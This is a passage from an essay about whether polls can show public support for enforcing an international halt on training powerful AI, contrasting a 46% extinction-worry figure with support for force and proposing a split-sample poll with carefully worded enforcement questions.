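Polls could in principle settle some of this. In 2023 the blogger who would have left out the two sentences cited a poll in which 46% of Americans, and 60% of adults under 30, were "somewhat or very concerned" that AI could end human life on Earth. He didn't give the sample size or the full question. A LessWrong commenter, also relying on polls, thought a vague delay would win a vote "by a landslide" and that even Yudkowsky's proposal might win easily.

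The second guess goes well beyond the evidence, because the 46% figure measures worry about extinction, while the disputed part of the essay is about enforcement. A person can be somewhat concerned about extinction and still oppose bombing anyone, as the first two of the four friends suggest when they ask for slower development and safeguards.

A useful poll would have to ask about enforcement directly and word the question carefully. "Should countries enforce a treaty on dangerous AI?" would probably do well, because it sounds like asking whether laws should be enforced. A question faithful to the essay would be closer to this: "Suppose most countries agree to stop training the most powerful AI systems, and one country that has not joined starts building a large data center. Should the others be willing to destroy it with an airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war?" Pollsters could ask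 half of a large sample the first question and the other half the second. The difference in support would be a fair estimate of how much support the plan loses when people hear about the force.
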